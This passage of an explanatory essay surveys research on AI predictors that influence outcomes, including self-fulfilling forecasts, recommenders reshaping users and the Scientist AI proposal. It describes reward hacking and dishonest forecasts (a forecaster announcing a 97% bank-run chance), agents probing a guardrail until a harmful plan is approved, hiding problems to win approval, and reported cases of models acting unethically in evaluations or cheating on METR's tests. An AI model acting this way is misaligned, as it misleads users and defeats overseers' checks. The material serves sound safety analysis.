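A predictor can also draw false conclusions from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks each box half the time, because that is how often the expert did.

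Suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this choice as one more observation of the expert, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid \text{box 1 chosen}) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5} = 1.$$

The model now assigns a probability of 1 to finding the prize, but half the time it will find the frog. It wrongly treats its own guess as evidence of what the expert knew. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, meaning an action that comes from outside the recorded pattern. The probability that the prize is in box 1 then stays at 0.5 until the model opens the box.

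The cleaning robot could make the same mistake if it learned from people who scrubbed dirty floors and left clean ones alone. In a room too dark for it to see that the floor was dirty, it might happen to wait, and then infer from its own waiting that the floor was clean. It would have the same false belief as the robot that mistook a picture on its lens for a clean floor, even though it hadn't touched its camera.

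Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant with a similar problem. It wrongly says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction, and repeats the mistake when asked again. Its first claim is now part of the conversation and seems to come from someone who knows the menu.

Reinforcement learning avoids this error because it treats actions as choices, not as evidence. The cleaning robot's transition model, B, does the same, since it specifies only what each action does to the floor. The problem also disappears if the model has all the information the expert had. Otherwise, a trainer can let the model act and then correct it with what the expert would have done. A large predictor cannot learn to distinguish choices from evidence just by observing more experts, however accurately it predicts them.

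### Predictions that change the outcome

A predictor whose output affects the world can reduce its error by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent used the delusion box to make its own inputs predictable. A forecaster can similarly use its forecasts to make people more predictable, without tampering with its sensors.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a run on a bank. If depositors read that a run is likely, they are more inclined to withdraw their money. When the AI announces a probability $p$, the true probability becomes

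$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Three announcements are self-fulfilling, in the sense that the true probability comes to match them exactly: 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the AI's loss, like a language model's, is the surprise of the outcome under the announced probability. Its expected losses are:

| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 0.302 |
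| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.252 |

An AI that chose its announcement to minimise this loss would announce about 97% and probably ruin the bank, because a near-certain run is easy to predict. This would be reward hacking with prediction error as the score, and the AI would do it without having any preference about what happens to the bank. The announcement would also be dishonest, because the AI would have calculated that the true chance of a run would be 94%.

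Normally, a loss of this kind is lowest for a forecaster that reports its real beliefs, which is why it works well for training. That guarantee assumes the forecast does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that without this assumption, and under fairly mild conditions, the report with the best score is almost never exactly honest. If a designer knows how much the forecast can influence the answer to a yes-or-no question, they can choose a scoring rule that keeps the report close to honest. No scoring rule can guarantee this when there are three or more possible outcomes.

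A prediction can help cause the outcome it predicts. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale argued in 2014 that a low credit score raises the cost of borrowing, which makes the person more likely to default. The lender then sees the default as confirmation of the score.

### The Predict-O-Matic

In his 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski explored the danger that a powerful prediction machine might start making self-fulfilling prophecies. John_Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* that an ordinary learning algorithm would not do this by default, because its prediction is not available to it until it has finished computing it. It would need extra machinery to search for a prediction that would come true once people had heard it, like a stock analyst who checks how the market will react before publishing a column.

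Demski answered in the comments that no search is necessary. If someone often does what the machine predicts, each prediction makes their behaviour a little more regular. The machine learns the new pattern, and its next prediction makes their behaviour more regular still.

Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, gave a small mathematical version. When the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time. When it predicts B, B always happens. The machine assumes that A has a fixed frequency, unaffected by its predictions, and predicts A as often as it estimates A occurs. If it starts by predicting A half the time, A happens 49.5% of the time. If it re-estimates the frequency after each long run of predictions, the estimate shrinks by 1% every time. After 100 runs it is about 18%, and eventually the machine predicts only B. Its predictions are then always correct, even though it never takes its own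 influence into account.

### Fixed data and influenced data

Lukas Finnveden suggested in the same discussion that the two sides had different kinds of training in mind. If a model learns from text that already exists, as language models do at first, it can lower its error only by predicting better, so it has no incentive to influence anyone. If it instead makes live predictions and learns from what happens next, its predictions help produce the data it learns from.

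Even then, much depends on the learning algorithm. Ordinary gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network, calculates how a small change in the model would have reduced the error on the outcomes that occurred, treating those outcomes as fixed. Suppose the newspaper's AI learns this way, moving each announcement towards the frequency of runs that resulted from the last one. It will settle at 10% if its first announcement was below 60%, and at 90% if it was above. An AI that starts above 60% still ruins the bank, but its announcement ends up honest and training gives it no preference between the outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this kind of training safer for that reason.

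Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a test of whether a learner would change its own data to make prediction easier. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each if it isn't trying to influence the data. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will have no randomness on the next step. If each number normally has a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number on every step adds about 0.25 to each step's error but removes 1 from the next step's, so the average falls to about 1.25.

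Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never sacrificed accuracy on one number to make the other predictable. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Many of these learners did so, especially when the population was large. Gradient descent still updated each learner to reduce only its immediate error, but selection between learners favoured any that had happened to make their own later predictions easier.

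Moving the learners between copies of the environment mostly solved the problem, because the benefit of a manipulation then went to whichever learner came next. The problem can also have causes other than an outer selection process. In a second test, a common reinforcement learning method, set to maximise only its immediate reward, still favoured actions that increased later rewards in three of five runs. Its present and previous actions usually matched in the data it learned from, and it did not separate their effects.

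### Recommender systems

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that recommends articles by predicting what users will click on. In the simulation, showing people a topic makes them more interested in it, and people who dislike the top article visit less often. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by learning about its users, changing their interests, or driving away those who are hard to predict.

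With population-based training, the recommender became more accurate and its users changed faster. Over 20 trials, typically only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak system could pass a test that a stronger one would fail. Moving recommenders between copies of the site, which had worked in the simpler tests, did not help much here.

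The researchers built these effects on users into the simulation, so it shows what a recommender could learn to do rather than what existing ones do. But companies do something similar to population-based training when they try several recommenders on live users and keep the one with the best results. Even if each version learned only from old records, this selection could favour one that made its users more predictable.

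Evidence from real platforms mostly concerns whether feeds change political attitudes, and it is mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change detectably. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X for ten days, which shifted their feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Neither experiment tested whether a recommender had learned to make its users easier to predict. To test this, researchers could randomly assign users to either a recommender that a company had selected for its live accuracy or one trained only on old records, then compare how predictable the two groups became.

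### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions but is not an agent. It would develop causal theories to explain its data and use them to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. A language model predicts what people would write about a new drug, whereas Scientist AI is supposed to estimate whether the drug works. It would have no lasting goals and could only calculate probabilities. The paper argues for the design but does not test a finished system. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

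*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the Scientist AI proposal as a bet that increasingly capable AI can be developed to explain things instead of acting as an open-ended agent. Scientist AI could speed up safety research and act as a guardrail by estimating whether another agent's plan would cause harm.

The main objection is that people want AI to get things done. Someone could ask Scientist AI which action would most probably achieve a goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. Together they would form an agent, and if the goal were a high score, Scientist AI could recommend a hack. Bengio and colleagues themselves consider how the system might acquire agency, either through someone modifying it or by accident.

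The guardrail would also become a target for the agent it supervised. If it missed one harmful plan in a hundred at random, an agent that submitted 100 harmful plans would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. A reward-trained agent might learn which kinds of plan the guardrail missed.

Its probabilities could also influence events, as the bank forecast did. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested a remedy: score a predictor only when nobody sees its answer. The newspaper's AI could then not improve its score by frightening depositors. But it would be estimating the chance of a run if nobody read the forecast, which could be very different from the chance after publication.

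### Predicting what people would endorse in hindsight

Another proposal lets a system act without using rewards. Developers train a model to answer questions, ask it which action people will consider best in hindsight, and have a program carry out that action. Supporters of the proposal argue that because the model only predicts people's judgement, it has no incentive to manipulate them.

But people can be wrong in hindsight too. Suppose scrubbing removes a coffee stain 80% of the time, while a rug always hides it and the tenant looks under the rug only 10% of the time. If the tenant approves whenever the floor looks clean, they will endorse scrubbing 80% of the time and the rug 90% of the time. An accurate predictor may therefore recommend the rug without any intent to deceive. The designer has removed the reward from training, but choosing the action people are most likely to endorse still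 treats their approval as a score.

The proposal addresses cases where the answer affects the judgement. Developers would train the model on examples in which the honest action was the right answer, such as winning a game without using a bug. Earlier versions of the model and a human reviewer would vet new examples. This could stop errors from accumulating, but it would not catch a mistake that all the reviewers shared, such as never looking under the rug.

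To check whether the model is trying to influence the world, an experimenter could tell it that they will put the queen of hearts on the table if it answers "yes" and a random card if it answers "no", and then ask whether the card will be a heart. A model that tries to make itself right should answer "yes", which guarantees that it is right. Under the proposal, a mere predictor should answer "no", because a random card is usually not a heart. However, a predictor that expected itself to answer "yes" would also be correct to do so. Both answers tend to make themselves true, as 10% and 90% do in the bank example, so the test cannot reliably separate the two kinds of model.

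### Whether language models already minimise prediction error

According to a more radical argument from 2026, language models are already agents that act to reduce prediction error. When a model can use tools, the text it produces has effects, and those effects become part of what it reads next. On this view, an action is a prediction that comes true because the model makes it. If writing "I will run the tests" reliably leads a model to run them, the sentence is both a forecast and a decision. A goal is a predicted outcome that depends on such actions. The model can therefore act without a reward or utility function, by trying to keep its picture of the world coherent.

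Supporters point to tests by Google DeepMind researchers in which Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a scenario as artificial but sometimes acted unethically anyway, including in about a quarter of the cases it took to be evaluations. Its behaviour also depended on whether it took the scenario to be a puzzle, a simulation or a trap. This makes sense for an agent that predicts what usually happens next in that kind of story, but would be odd for one with fixed goals that was trying to look good.

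Reward training could explain the same pattern. A model that has earned rewards for solving puzzles may do whatever it takes to solve anything that looks like one. The argument also has the weakness that Sun and Firestone found in answers to the dark-room problem: after any behaviour, a theorist can claim that it fitted the model's most coherent picture of the world. Testing the argument would require measuring a model's predictions before it acts and showing that they forecast its actions better than its past rewards do.

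Training reduces a model's prediction error on text, but in normal use the model keeps its parameters fixed and does not calculate a loss for what it reads next. It may act in ways that make its surroundings more predictable, but having learned by predicting text doesn't establish this.

If the argument is right, it weakens the case for replacing rewards with prediction error, because GPT-5.6 Sol would be an agent that minimises prediction error, and it cheated in METR's tests. A supporter of the replacement could reply that reward training had taught Sol to predict that it would cheat. But that would mean an agent that acts only to fulfil its predictions can still cheat if its training has led it to expect to.
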